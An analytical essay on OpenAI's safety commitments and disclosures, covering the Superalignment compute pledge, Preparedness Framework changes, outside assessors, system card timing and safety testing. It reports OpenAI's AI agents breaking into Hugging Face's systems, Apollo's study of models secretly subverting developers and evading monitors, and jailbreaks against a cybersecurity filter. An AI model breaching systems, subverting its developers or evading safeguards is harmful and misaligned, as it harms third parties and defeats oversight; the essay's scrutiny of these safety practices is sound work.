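Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, offered a third reading, that the worries about GPT-2 look silly only in hindsight because nobody knew in advance what the model would make possible. He supported gradual deployment provided that the developer uses it partly to find out when to stop. But he overstated how far GPT-2 met that condition when he wrote that OpenAI could still turn the model off. OpenAI could cancel the next stage of the release, but it could not recall a model that people had already downloaded.

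The disagreement affects how one judges OpenAI's later, less cautious releases. They may show that the company learned if its caution in 2019 was a mistake based on a discarded theory, but they look more like a decline if that caution was a reasonable response to uncertainty. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that OpenAI had not made the case that its new standards were better than its earlier ones. He also pointed out that learning from each release works best when the changes between models are small and frequent, which OpenAI could not guarantee.

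### GPT-3 and GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-3 in June 2020 only through its API, so it could withdraw access. Seven months earlier, Solaiman and colleagues had warned that a public interface for generating text in bulk would let unskilled people misuse it, and called this a substantial threat. OpenAI reviewed customers' applications partly to prevent such misuse. In November 2021 it dropped the waiting list for developers in supported countries, saying that better safeguards made wider access possible.

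The API also gave OpenAI a commercial reason to keep its models private, since customers would not pay for access to something they could download. Withholding GPT-3 is therefore weaker evidence of caution than withholding GPT-2. OpenAI's leaders also saw commercial uses for openness. In an October 2022 email to the board, released in Musk's lawsuit and quoted in Willison (2026), Altman proposed releasing a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers. He wanted to do this before a competitor did, because he thought it would discourage similar releases and make it harder for new ventures to raise money. The quoted passage does not mention misuse. In 2019, OpenAI had cited competitors' progress as a reason to think that releasing GPT-2 would do little extra harm.

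By the time of that email, OpenAI was testing GPT-4. It had finished training the model in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, and said it spent more than six months of that period making the model safer. ChatGPT, which ran on an earlier model, came out in between. Shortly before GPT-4's release, OpenAI wrote that it was becoming "increasingly cautious" as its systems approached AGI, and that it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the balance of benefits and risks shifted.

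OpenAI chose to spend months testing GPT-4 before releasing it, just as it had chosen to delay GPT-2, so both decisions are better evidence of its caution than of its critics' influence. But by 2023 OpenAI had paying customers and competitors hurrying to respond to ChatGPT, so it had more to lose by waiting than it did in 2019. GPT-4 is therefore a fairer standard than GPT-2 for judging the shorter testing periods that OpenAI allowed some later models.

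## Safety promises compared with what was delivered

OpenAI told the public about GPT-4's six months of safety work when it released the model, so there was no earlier promise to compare that work with. Some of its later commitments were specific enough for outsiders to check against what it delivered. These checks show how reliable OpenAI is, but little about how much its critics influenced it. OpenAI's response to complaints that it had fallen short is better evidence of their influence.

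### A fifth of the compute

In July 2023, OpenAI gave itself four years to solve superintelligence alignment, the problem of getting AI that is far smarter than people to do what people intend. It assigned the work mainly to a new Superalignment team led by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike. They wanted to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and then run it on vast amounts of computing power.

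OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) words its compute pledge in two ways. In the summary at the top, the company said it was starting a team and "dedicating 20% of the compute we’ve secured to date to this effort". Further down, it promised "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years" to the problem of superintelligence alignment. It called the team its chief bet in basic research but expected many teams to contribute. It did not say how much compute it had secured or when it would provide any of the promised share.

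The amount of compute promised depends heavily on how those gaps are filled. Suppose that OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023, used 100 in the following year, and tripled its use every year after that. The growth rate is invented. The table compares three versions of the promise: 20 units in total, spread evenly; 20 units every year; and a fifth of whatever compute the company had at the time.

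| Year | Company's total | 20 units over four years | 20 units every year | A fifth of the current total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5 (5%) | 20 (20%) | 20 (20%) |
| 2 | 300 | 5 (1.7%) | 20 (6.7%) | 60 (20%) |
| 3 | 900 | 5 (0.6%) | 20 (2.2%) | 180 (20%) |
| 4 | 2,700 | 5 (0.2%) | 20 (0.7%) | 540 (20%) |
| All four | 4,000 | 20 (0.5%) | 80 (2%) | 800 (20%) |

The most generous reading of the pledge would require forty times as much computing power from OpenAI as the least generous. The phrase "secured to date" rules out the most generous reading, unless OpenAI was counting capacity it had ordered for later years. But the headline number was easy to misread. The South China Morning Post, for example, reported that the mission would take up a fifth of OpenAI's computing power.

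OpenAI dissolved the team after ten months. A few days later, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cited half a dozen people who knew the team's work and spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their shares. All of them said the team never received anything close to 20% of the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team drew on the company's ordinary compute budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers could also request extra chips between budget meetings, but executives routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn.

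One of these people said that nobody ever told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the compute in the fourth.

Kahn's sources disagreed about when the team's compute shortage began. Leike had complained about the shortage when he resigned. Five sources supported him and said it got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Altman with Sutskever's vote and Altman returned within days. Sutskever never came back to work, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to win disputes over chips. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start. If so, OpenAI's leaders were already falling short of their pledge when it was new and Sutskever was still there to defend it.

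Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported a more precise figure in The New Yorker in April 2026. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's account in *OpenAI #16*, four people who had worked on or closely with the team said it received 1% to 2% of the company's compute. A researcher on the team added that most of this was on OpenAI's oldest cluster, which had the worst chips. The researchers believed the company was keeping better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. When Leike complained to Murati, she reportedly told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic.

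Taken literally, these accounts don't prove that OpenAI broke its promise. On an even schedule, the team would have received only about 4 of its 20 units in ten months, so one would expect "nothing close to 20%". Whether 1% to 2% was too little depends on how fast the company was growing. If OpenAI's total was still 100 units, the team was getting 1 or 2 units a year and was well behind schedule. If the total had tripled, the team was getting 3 to 6, which is about on schedule. Some of the four people may also have spoken to Kahn.

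The refusals and Murati's reported remark are harder to explain away. If the chief technology officer considered the commitment unrealistic, OpenAI probably had no schedule for delivering the rest of the compute.

In the summer of 2024, OpenAI told US senators, in response to their questions, that it had always intended its computing pledge for safety work across the company, not for one team, and that it was still upholding the pledge. Altman also restated the pledge in public. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* describes it as a promise to devote at least 20% of the company's computing resources to safety measures.

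OpenAI was right that the pledge was not limited to the new team, since it wrote in its original announcement that many teams would contribute. But it was wrong to extend the pledge to safety in general, because the 2023 promise was for superintelligence alignment. In the same announcement, OpenAI wrote that the new team's work came "in addition to" its existing work on the safety of ChatGPT and on misuse, bias and other risks. If that existing work counts, OpenAI could meet much of the pledge with work it was already doing.

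This was a weak response to criticism. The complaint was that alignment researchers could not get chips, and OpenAI answered by counting more kinds of work toward the pledge, without saying how much compute any of it had used. The pledge itself may have been a better sign of responsiveness. Leike told The New Yorker that it had been effective at retaining staff, which suggests that in 2023 OpenAI's leaders cared what its safety researchers thought of the company, or at least whether they would leave. The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI could still fulfill the least demanding interpretation of the pledge, and could demonstrate this by publishing a tally of the compute used.

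Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that, as of August 2026, OpenAI's new monitoring of its models adds about 20% in compute overhead. This is a large amount of compute, but it is a different quantity from the 20% in the 2023 pledge. It is used to monitor current models and would count towards the pledge only on OpenAI's broad reading.

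### Two versions of the Preparedness Framework

Critics who want to hold OpenAI to its Preparedness Framework also have to track changes to its rules. Under the first version, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI graded each model's risk in four categories as low, medium, high or critical, both with and without safeguards. It could release a model only if all of the grades with safeguards were medium or below, and could continue developing it only if all of those grades were high or below.

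OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) kept only the two highest grades, applied them to a model's capabilities instead of its risk, and required safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

| Provision | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tracked risks | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; model autonomy | Biological and chemical threats; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement |
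| Risks with a looser commitment to study them | None listed, but a continuing search for unknown risks | Five, including nuclear threats, models that copy themselves, and models that undermine safeguards |
| Scale of harm | Hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or severe harm or death for "many individuals" | Hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or death or grave injury for thousands |
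| Rule for release | Risk with safeguards must be medium or below | A model at High needs safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk |
| Rule for development | Risk with safeguards must be high or below | At Critical, development halts until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Testing | Includes versions fine-tuned for the misuse in question | Methods that suit frequent releases, with periodic deeper checks |
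| A competitor's conduct | No exception in the release rule | OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system |

The 2023 limit on releases applied to the risk that remained after safeguards. Under either version of the framework, OpenAI could release a model capable of helping a novice make a biological weapon, provided safeguards prevented the model from giving such help. Some coverage made the release rule sound looser than it was. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, wrote that OpenAI had previously refused to release anything above medium risk and would now consider releasing high-risk models. The 2023 version did set a fixed mark on a published scale, whereas the word "sufficiently" in the newer version leaves more to judgement. An internal group advises on whether the safeguards are good enough, OpenAI's leaders accept or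 reject its advice, and a committee of the board oversees them.

OpenAI also changed its thresholds for critical risk, lowering the one for cyberattacks and raising the one for self-improvement. For cyberattacks, the 2023 definition included a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity "across all software projects" without human help. The 2025 definition required such flaws only in many well-protected critical systems, which a model would reach sooner. For self-improvement, a model was critical in 2023 if it could do AI research entirely on its own, for example by finding and confirming a way to get the same result with half the compute. In 2025, it had to be a superhuman research scientist, or produce a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keep up that pace for several months. A company that relied on the second 2025 test for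 self-improvement would halt only after months of accelerated progress, when stopping might be hardest.

OpenAI had stopped testing models before release for their ability to persuade or manipulate people. It said it would instead rely on its terms of service, which restrict political campaigning and lobbying, and monitor for violations. Oren Etzioni, who had applauded the intention behind GPT-2's staged release, called the change a mistake given how persuasive language models were becoming, and wondered whether OpenAI was "simply focused on chasing revenues". Courtney Radsch, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, objected that persuasion could be extremely dangerous for children or people under authoritarian governments. But a safety researcher at another organization told Goldman and Kahn that terms of service were a reasonable way to handle persuasion, because it is difficult to measure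 before release and vaguer than the risk of a weapons attack. This is a reason to drop the release threshold, but OpenAI could have kept testing and published the results without one.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, noticed that the company no longer required tests of fine-tuned models, which are finished models trained further on specialized material. Someone who wanted help with a weapon might fine-tune a model, so testing such versions gives a better idea of the worst case. Adler accused OpenAI of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", though he was happy overall that it had updated the framework, which it was not strictly required to do.

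The provision on competitors drew the broadest objection. OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Its announcement set conditions for doing so: OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had actually changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably meaning more protective than the competitor's.

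The argument for this provision is about marginal risk. If anyone can already get dangerous help from a competitor's model, OpenAI adds little danger by offering a similar one, and it would lose customers without protecting anybody if it withheld its own. OpenAI had reasoned similarly about GPT-2. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the company, replied that competitive pressure governed its decisions and that nothing it said about safety was "carved in stone". Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute saw a "race to the bottom".

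The critics were right that the provision weakens the framework as a promise. A commitment matters most when competition makes it hard to keep, but OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements in those circumstances. If several developers adopted the same rule, the least careful of them could lower the standard for all. OpenAI did say it would announce any adjustment, so outsiders would at least find out if it keeps its word.

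OpenAI gave four reasons for revising the framework: stronger models would need more planning, more frequent releases required tests that could keep up, more laboratories were building frontier models, and it had learned from experience. None of these was a response to public criticism. The second reflects commercialization most clearly, since a company that releases products more often has less time for slow tests. But some changes moved toward what critics wanted. The Decoder noted that OpenAI would begin publishing reports on how well its safeguards worked, alongside its capability reports. Other experts welcomed the clearer categories and the attention to models that evade safeguards.

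OpenAI does not seem to have reversed the changes that critics objected to in April 2025. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that its new model Astra was the first to reach the framework's Critical threshold, which it did in cybersecurity. The announcement still linked to the 2025 version of the framework, although OpenAI had by then promised to rewrite it. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework*, the company said in August that its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that mostly dated from 2023. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited early evidence about Astra and a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It said that OpenAI's stricter measures were not solely a response to that breach. The events of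 a few weeks thus had a more visible effect on the framework than the objections published over the previous sixteen months.

Astra was also the first test of the framework at the Critical level. In August, before it had settled on that designation, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, kept its largest planned run on hold and stopped many Astra-related projects until they met a tougher security standard. It therefore took some of the steps required by the rule on halting development before that rule strictly applied. But OpenAI still decided for itself which work to stop and when the safeguards were good enough to resume.

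Some of these commitments are no longer entirely voluntary. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the basic requirements of a California law on catastrophic risks and of the European Union's code of practice for AI models. The document partly overlaps with the Preparedness Framework.

### Employee-like access for outside evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Altman promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. Anthropic had just made a similar pledge, and details of the attack on Hugging Face had alarmed people in the field. An outside evaluator who works inside a laboratory in this way is called an embedded assessor.

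Earlier evaluators had worked with much less. In June, METR, a research organization that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol through the company's API under a non-disclosure agreement (METR, 2026). OpenAI let METR read the model's unedited reasoning and answered a questionnaire, but its communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated at OpenAI's office. They had two days at first and six in all, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). There was so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

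OpenAI announced its new programme on 16 November, about nine weeks after Altman's promise. According to OpenAI's description, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, assessors may receive saved versions of models from different stages of training, source code, training data, monitoring systems, technical documents, and conversations with the staff responsible. They would get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needed. OpenAI agreed separate terms with each of the four organizations.

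| Assessor | What it will examine | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether its safeguards would detect this | Six people for four months; OpenAI chooses which staff they may interview |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward | One run, within agreed access; a second assessment, of monitoring, awaits agreement on its scope |
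| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; selected models, documents and researchers; no publication of results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models, to monitor training and correct unwanted behaviour | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but will also publish some of what it learns |

Apollo has the most clearly defined task. It will examine four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, that demanding tests do not provoke such behaviour, that no model has attempted subversion during internal use, and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind such attempts. It will publish two reports, which will include the questions it could not answer.

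OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions. This looks better than METR's arrangement in June, when OpenAI had to approve the whole post. The rules on interviews are stricter. Mowshowitz, who quotes the terms at length, reports that Apollo cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer told Apollo that managers had ignored a warning from a monitoring system, but OpenAI declined to confirm this and Apollo found no record of it, the report could mention the refusal and how it limited the conclusions, but not the engineer's claim.

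Employees cannot easily approach the assessors in private either. If someone OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo's terms require it to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR report carried by Boise State Public Radio, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees at all. None of the four can read the internal Slack messages in which OpenAI's staff discuss their work. Von Arx asked readers to imagine being an employee who could talk about the company only with approved colleagues and could not use Slack.

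Under these restrictions, the assessors can test claims that OpenAI gives them, but they are less likely to learn of problems that nobody at OpenAI has chosen to show them. Mowshowitz points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which he regards as the main purpose of such evaluators. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. He still welcomed the programme, as did Nathan Calvin, who also criticised its narrow scope. Calvin considered the individual projects reasonable if OpenAI treats them as a first step.

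Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed in October were less forgiving. One of them, Tomek Korbak, who had been the technical contact for two of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. Another, Mikita Balesni, wrote that in his last week he had watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public commitment, and wrote that nobody had a good answer. All three may resent the company, but Korbak and Balesni were describing work they had seen firsthand, and the published terms support their complaint about access.

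OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expected to "deepen these relationships over time". It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list and can request official statements about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, described the access as deep and said it covered some of the most sensitive tools and models the company's researchers use. OpenAI has legitimate reasons for some limits, since a leaked model or a stolen training method could do harm.

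Altman had set a standard himself, so the lack of an industry standard is a poor excuse. METR had also published a proposal in October, which said that outside experts should ideally have access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have", including training code. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assignment was less expansive than METR had proposed. The pilot therefore falls well short of the access an employee would have, although it gives outsiders more time and material than they had in the summer.

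Sources also disagree about whether outside pressure produced the programme. ITPro wrote that OpenAI admitted political pressure had forced it to act, but in the sentence ITPro quotes, OpenAI said only that the assessments support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. Mowshowitz wrote that nobody was forcing OpenAI to do anything, and noticed that the company mentioned the accord but not Altman's promise. The timing of that promise suggests that OpenAI was matching Anthropic after the Hugging Face attack had made refusal embarrassing. Safety researchers may deserve some credit for making the attack a scandal, but there is no evidence in the record that separates their influence from Anthropic's.

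OpenAI answered the complaints about the pilot itself within days, too soon for them to have changed much. Transluce and OpenAI plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with access to more models and to information about how test results affect release decisions. If OpenAI also widens access to its staff, it will have moved closer to what Altman promised and to what its critics asked for.

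## What OpenAI published about its models' safety, and when

Most people who want to judge an OpenAI model don't have an assessor's access to the company, so they depend on what it publishes about its own tests, mainly in system cards. A system card is most useful on the day of release, when customers are deciding whether to use the model. The lag between a model's release and its card is one of the few parts of OpenAI's safety work that anyone can measure.

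### Release dates and card dates

| Model or product | Release | System card | Lag in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 14 March 2023 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 8 August 2024 | 87 |
| o1 | 5 December 2024 | 5 December 2024 | 0 |
| Deep research | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 23 |
| GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 | 27 February 2025 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None | No card |
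| o3 and o4-mini | 16 April 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 0 |
| ChatGPT agent | 17 July 2025 | 17 July 2025 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 7 August 2025 | 0 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | 5 February 2026 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | By 26 October 2026 | At most 53 |
| GPT-6 Cyber | 5 November 2026 | By the end of November 2026 | At most 25 |

The table covers OpenAI's main new models since GPT-4, two agents that carry out tasks on the web (deep research and ChatGPT agent), and GPT-6 Cyber, the most recent launch on the list. It leaves out image models, smaller versions and most upgrades within a series. It includes two upgrades, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.3-Codex, because critics objected to how OpenAI handled them, so it probably exaggerates how often something went wrong.

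The last two lags are upper limits and may be zero. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists a 26 October addendum to Astra's card, so the card existed by then. GPT-6 Cyber's card was on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* site in November.

GPT-4o had the longest confirmed lag. People could use the model for almost three months before OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) disclosed the risk grades, under the first Preparedness Framework, that had justified releasing it. Stein-Perlman (2024), in a piece also titled *GPT-4o System Card*, greeted the document with "At last" and pointed out that two outside groups, METR and Apollo Research, had run their tests after deployment, too late to affect the decision to release.

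Leaving aside Astra and GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI published a card on the day for seven of the ten releases. The three exceptions fell within eleven months, and the cards for o1 and GPT-4.5 came out on time during the same period. The lags did not steadily rise or fall. After April 2025, the next four releases with known dates all had cards on the first day, although OpenAI's sales were growing quickly. If dependence on revenue were delaying cards, more should have been late in that period. This could be a decline followed by a recovery, but three exceptions are too few to rule out chance.

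OpenAI was still late with some subsequent disclosures about updates to existing models. It changed ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025 to improve responses to users in distress, and published the test results afterwards in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*. It was much quicker with GPT-5.5. According to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' online documents, OpenAI dated the GPT-5.5 system card 23 April 2026 and expanded it the next day to cover safeguards for the API.

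### Deep research

Deep research is an agent that searches the web, reads what it finds and writes a report. In *Introducing deep research* (2025), OpenAI said the agent could do in tens of minutes what would take a person many hours. The company first offered it to ChatGPT Pro subscribers, who paid $200 a month.

In *We're in Deep Research*, Zvi Mowshowitz criticized OpenAI for launching deep research without a system card, an account of red-teaming (having people attack a system to find its weaknesses), or an explanation of why both were missing. OpenAI had published a card for o3-mini, a small model, two days earlier, but deep research ran on the much stronger o3, which OpenAI had not yet released. Mowshowitz thought deep research was probably safe but objected that nobody outside the company could know. OpenAI had published results showing a large improvement on a very difficult exam,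 so outsiders could see that the product was more capable than its predecessors but not how the company had tested it for harm.

OpenAI published the card 23 days after the Pro launch. Subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, at $20 a month, got access the same day (Willison, 2025, *Deep research System Card*). OpenAI said in the card, *Deep research*, that it had tested the product before the Pro launch. In its announcement, *Deep research System Card*, it said it had taken time for more human and automated testing of some risks before widening access. It said it had also strengthened protections for personal information found online and trained the model to resist malicious instructions hidden in web pages.

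On this account, OpenAI released deep research in stages, giving it to a small group first and testing it further before giving it to a larger one. That is a reasonable way to introduce a new kind of product, but OpenAI chose the first group by what they were willing to pay, which does not show whether they would misuse it. OpenAI was also less open than it had been with GPT-2, when it published a paper and explained its worries on the first day. For deep research, it gave its explanation only after the first stage was over. It did not publish its account of o3's own safety until 16 April, 73 days after the first customers began using a product built on that model.

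Critics' complaints were probably not the reason OpenAI published the card. The company released it on the day of the wider launch, which suggests that the product schedule determined the date. The criticism had no effect if OpenAI had always planned to issue the card then.

### GPT-4.1 and the meaning of "frontier"

OpenAI released the GPT-4.1 family on 14 April 2025 and said it beat some of the company's existing models on certain tests, especially in programming. Spokesperson Shaokyi Amdo told TechCrunch that "GPT-4.1 is not a frontier model" and would therefore get no separate safety report (*OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report*, 2025). Google was facing a similar complaint over Gemini 2.5 Pro. Critics said that releasing the model without a safety report broke promises Google had made to the US government and at an international summit (Nolan and Kahn, *Google's latest AI model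 is missing a key safety report*, 2025).

The exemption has a sensible rationale. Frontier models are among the most capable in existence, so the gravest dangers should appear in them first. Two days after GPT-4.1, OpenAI released o3, a stronger model overall. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* reported that neither model reached the Preparedness Framework's High threshold in any category. If o3 could not give enough help with a weapon to reach that threshold, GPT-4.1 was unlikely to. A full report on every minor version would also take time that safety researchers could spend on stronger models.

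But much of a system card covers problems short of catastrophe, such as how often a model invents facts, gives harmful advice or is tricked, and a weaker model can do worse on all of these. Results for o3 also could not substitute for results for GPT-4.1, because OpenAI said its reasoning models could think through its safety policies before answering, and GPT-4.1 was not a reasoning model. Businesses were deciding whether to build products on GPT-4.1, and *Lacking AI Safety Net, Some Powerful Models Come With Trust Issues* described alarm among both businesses and experts. OpenAI also decided for itself which models counted as frontier, so it could have used the same excuse for almost any release that was not its strongest.

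The exemption is therefore convincing for the worst risks but weak for ordinary ones. A short document with the ordinary results would have met most of the objection, and OpenAI later began to publish such documents, though it never said that the complaints had changed its mind. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* covers a whole family of models, including the replacement for GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest model in the GPT-4.1 family. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1* is an addendum with updated results for that model. Even the faster, lighter version of GPT-5.5 got its own card, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026). These documents gave critics much of what they had wanted for GPT-4.1, and OpenAI was still issuing addenda in October 2026.

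### How long OpenAI tested its models

Three days before OpenAI released GPT-4.1, the Financial Times reported that the company had cut the time for safety tests from months to days (relayed in Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025)). According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), the newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, who said the tests had become less thorough and had fewer resources. Some evaluators had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quoted a current tester who thought the company should be getting more cautious as its models improved.

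OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. When another reporter asked about the story the following week, a spokesperson referred to the new version of the Preparedness Framework.

The comparison with GPT-4 may overstate the cut in testing time. OpenAI's six months included work to make GPT-4 behave better, whereas the later figure was the time evaluators had to run their tests. Automation can save time when a test consists of thousands of fixed questions, but it helps less with unforeseen dangers, which people usually find by spending time with a model. So OpenAI explained how it could run the same tests faster, but did not answer the complaint that its testing had become less thorough.

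OpenAI's own figures are hard to compare with this account. The company said in a submission to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, a voluntary reporting scheme, that red-teamers had access to GPT-4o for several months before deployment. But they tested successive snapshots from training, so a tester could have had months with early versions and only days with the finished one.

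OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) has similar limits. Red-teamers spent 3,526 hours testing the model's new cybersecurity filter between December 2025 and January 2026, but they tested it on earlier models, GPT-5.2 Thinking and GPT-5.2-Codex. They found six "universal jailbreaks", prompts that got harmful material past the filter on all six test requests, and 132 cases in which the filter failed to block something it should have. The UK's AI Security Institute later wrote a jailbreak in about ten hours of manual work that succeeded on 78% of a set of forbidden requests, given up to 200 attempts at each. OpenAI promised to fix the red-teamers' jailbreaks but judged that they were no reason to stop the launch, because it had other safeguards.

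OpenAI deserves credit for publishing such unflattering results. The results also show that testers can find a serious weakness in a day or two, so the number of days spent testing is a crude measure of care. Whether a bad result can delay a release matters at least as much, and a company that has already set its launch date can't easily delay it.

### The safety evaluations hub

On 14 May 2025, a month after the GPT-4.1 release, OpenAI opened the *Safety evaluations hub* (2025), a web page where people can compare its models on selected safety tests. System cards record results at launch, but OpenAI promised on the new page to share results on an ongoing basis. Wiggers (2025) reported in *OpenAI pledges to publish AI safety test results more often* that the company intended to update the page with "major model updates".

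The hub opened with four groups of tests, all of them on text:

| Tests | What they measure |
|---|---|
| Disallowed content | Whether a model refuses requests that break OpenAI's rules, and whether it also refuses harmless ones |
| Jailbreaks | Whether a model resists prompts written to get round its training |
| Hallucinations | How often a model answers correctly, and how often it makes something up |
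| Instruction hierarchy | Whether a model obeys OpenAI's system messages over a developer's, and a developer's over a user's |

An automatic grader scores the answers on disallowed content. For one of the jailbreak tests, OpenAI counts only the most effective tenth of the attacks on each prompt. If it tried 30 techniques, the score would depend on the three that worked best. This is a reasonable way to model an attacker who can keep trying. The hallucination tests include about 4,000 short factual questions, which the models had to answer without searching the web.

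OpenAI called the hub a "snapshot" and directed readers to its system cards for a fuller picture. At launch, the hub had no results on help with weapons, on images or speech, or on the behavior of agents that can use a computer. Its results were already part of OpenAI's system cards, so the hub mostly made existing disclosures easier to compare. Publishing it required little from the company, and it did not include how long anyone had spent testing a model.

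Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* presented the hub as OpenAI's answer to claims that it was not taking safety seriously, and cited the Financial Times story. The timing fits, since the hub opened 33 days after that story. OpenAI described the hub as part of a company-wide effort "to communicate more proactively about safety", which may acknowledge complaints about its communication. Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* also reported transparency as the aim. But OpenAI named no critic or complaint, and no dated plan or staff testimony shows why it built the hub. The evidence for a link is therefore limited to the timing, one suggestive phrase and a journalist's interpretation. Even if the criticism did prompt the hub, it met a demand for more published results but did not address the complaint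 about rushed testing.

OpenAI seems to have maintained the hub for at least some months. Its *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (October 2025) still linked to the page. An undated tutorial, *OpenAI Safety Evaluations Hub*, describes a newer version of the factual questions than the one used at launch, so the company probably revised the page at least once. There is no clear evidence of an update in 2026. By November 2026, the safety links at the foot of OpenAI's news pages led to its Deployment safety site, where it publishes system cards and addenda, but not to the hub.

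Moving readers to that site does not necessarily reduce disclosure, because the cards contain more than the hub did, but it makes comparison over time harder. OpenAI explained in the GPT-5.3-Codex card that its older tests of disallowed content had become too easy to show differences between models, so it had replaced them with a set built from conversations that its existing models handled badly. Scores on the new set cannot be compared with those from the 2025 hub. Readers could tell whether the models had become safer only if OpenAI ran old and new models on the same tests.

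### When disclosure became compulsory

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, made part of this voluntary practice a legal duty. Its central requirements are that major AI companies publish a framework for preventing catastrophic risks, follow it, and make no misleading statements about their compliance (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The law covers incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage.

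SB 53 also requires developers to publish a report on each new frontier model by the day they deploy it. The largest developers must summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card can include all of this information. The law defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, with a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so a developer can no longer exempt a model just by saying it isn't frontier. OpenAI could still release a model like GPT-4.1 without a report if it fell below the threshold.

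When OpenAI published the GPT-5 system card on release day in August 2025, no California law required it to. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first release in the table after SB 53 took effect, and if the model met the law's definition, OpenAI had to publish a report that day. Outsiders can no longer tell whether it would have done so anyway. In 2026, OpenAI can still make voluntary disclosures by publishing more than the law requires, such as hallucination rates or the number of jailbreaks its testers found.

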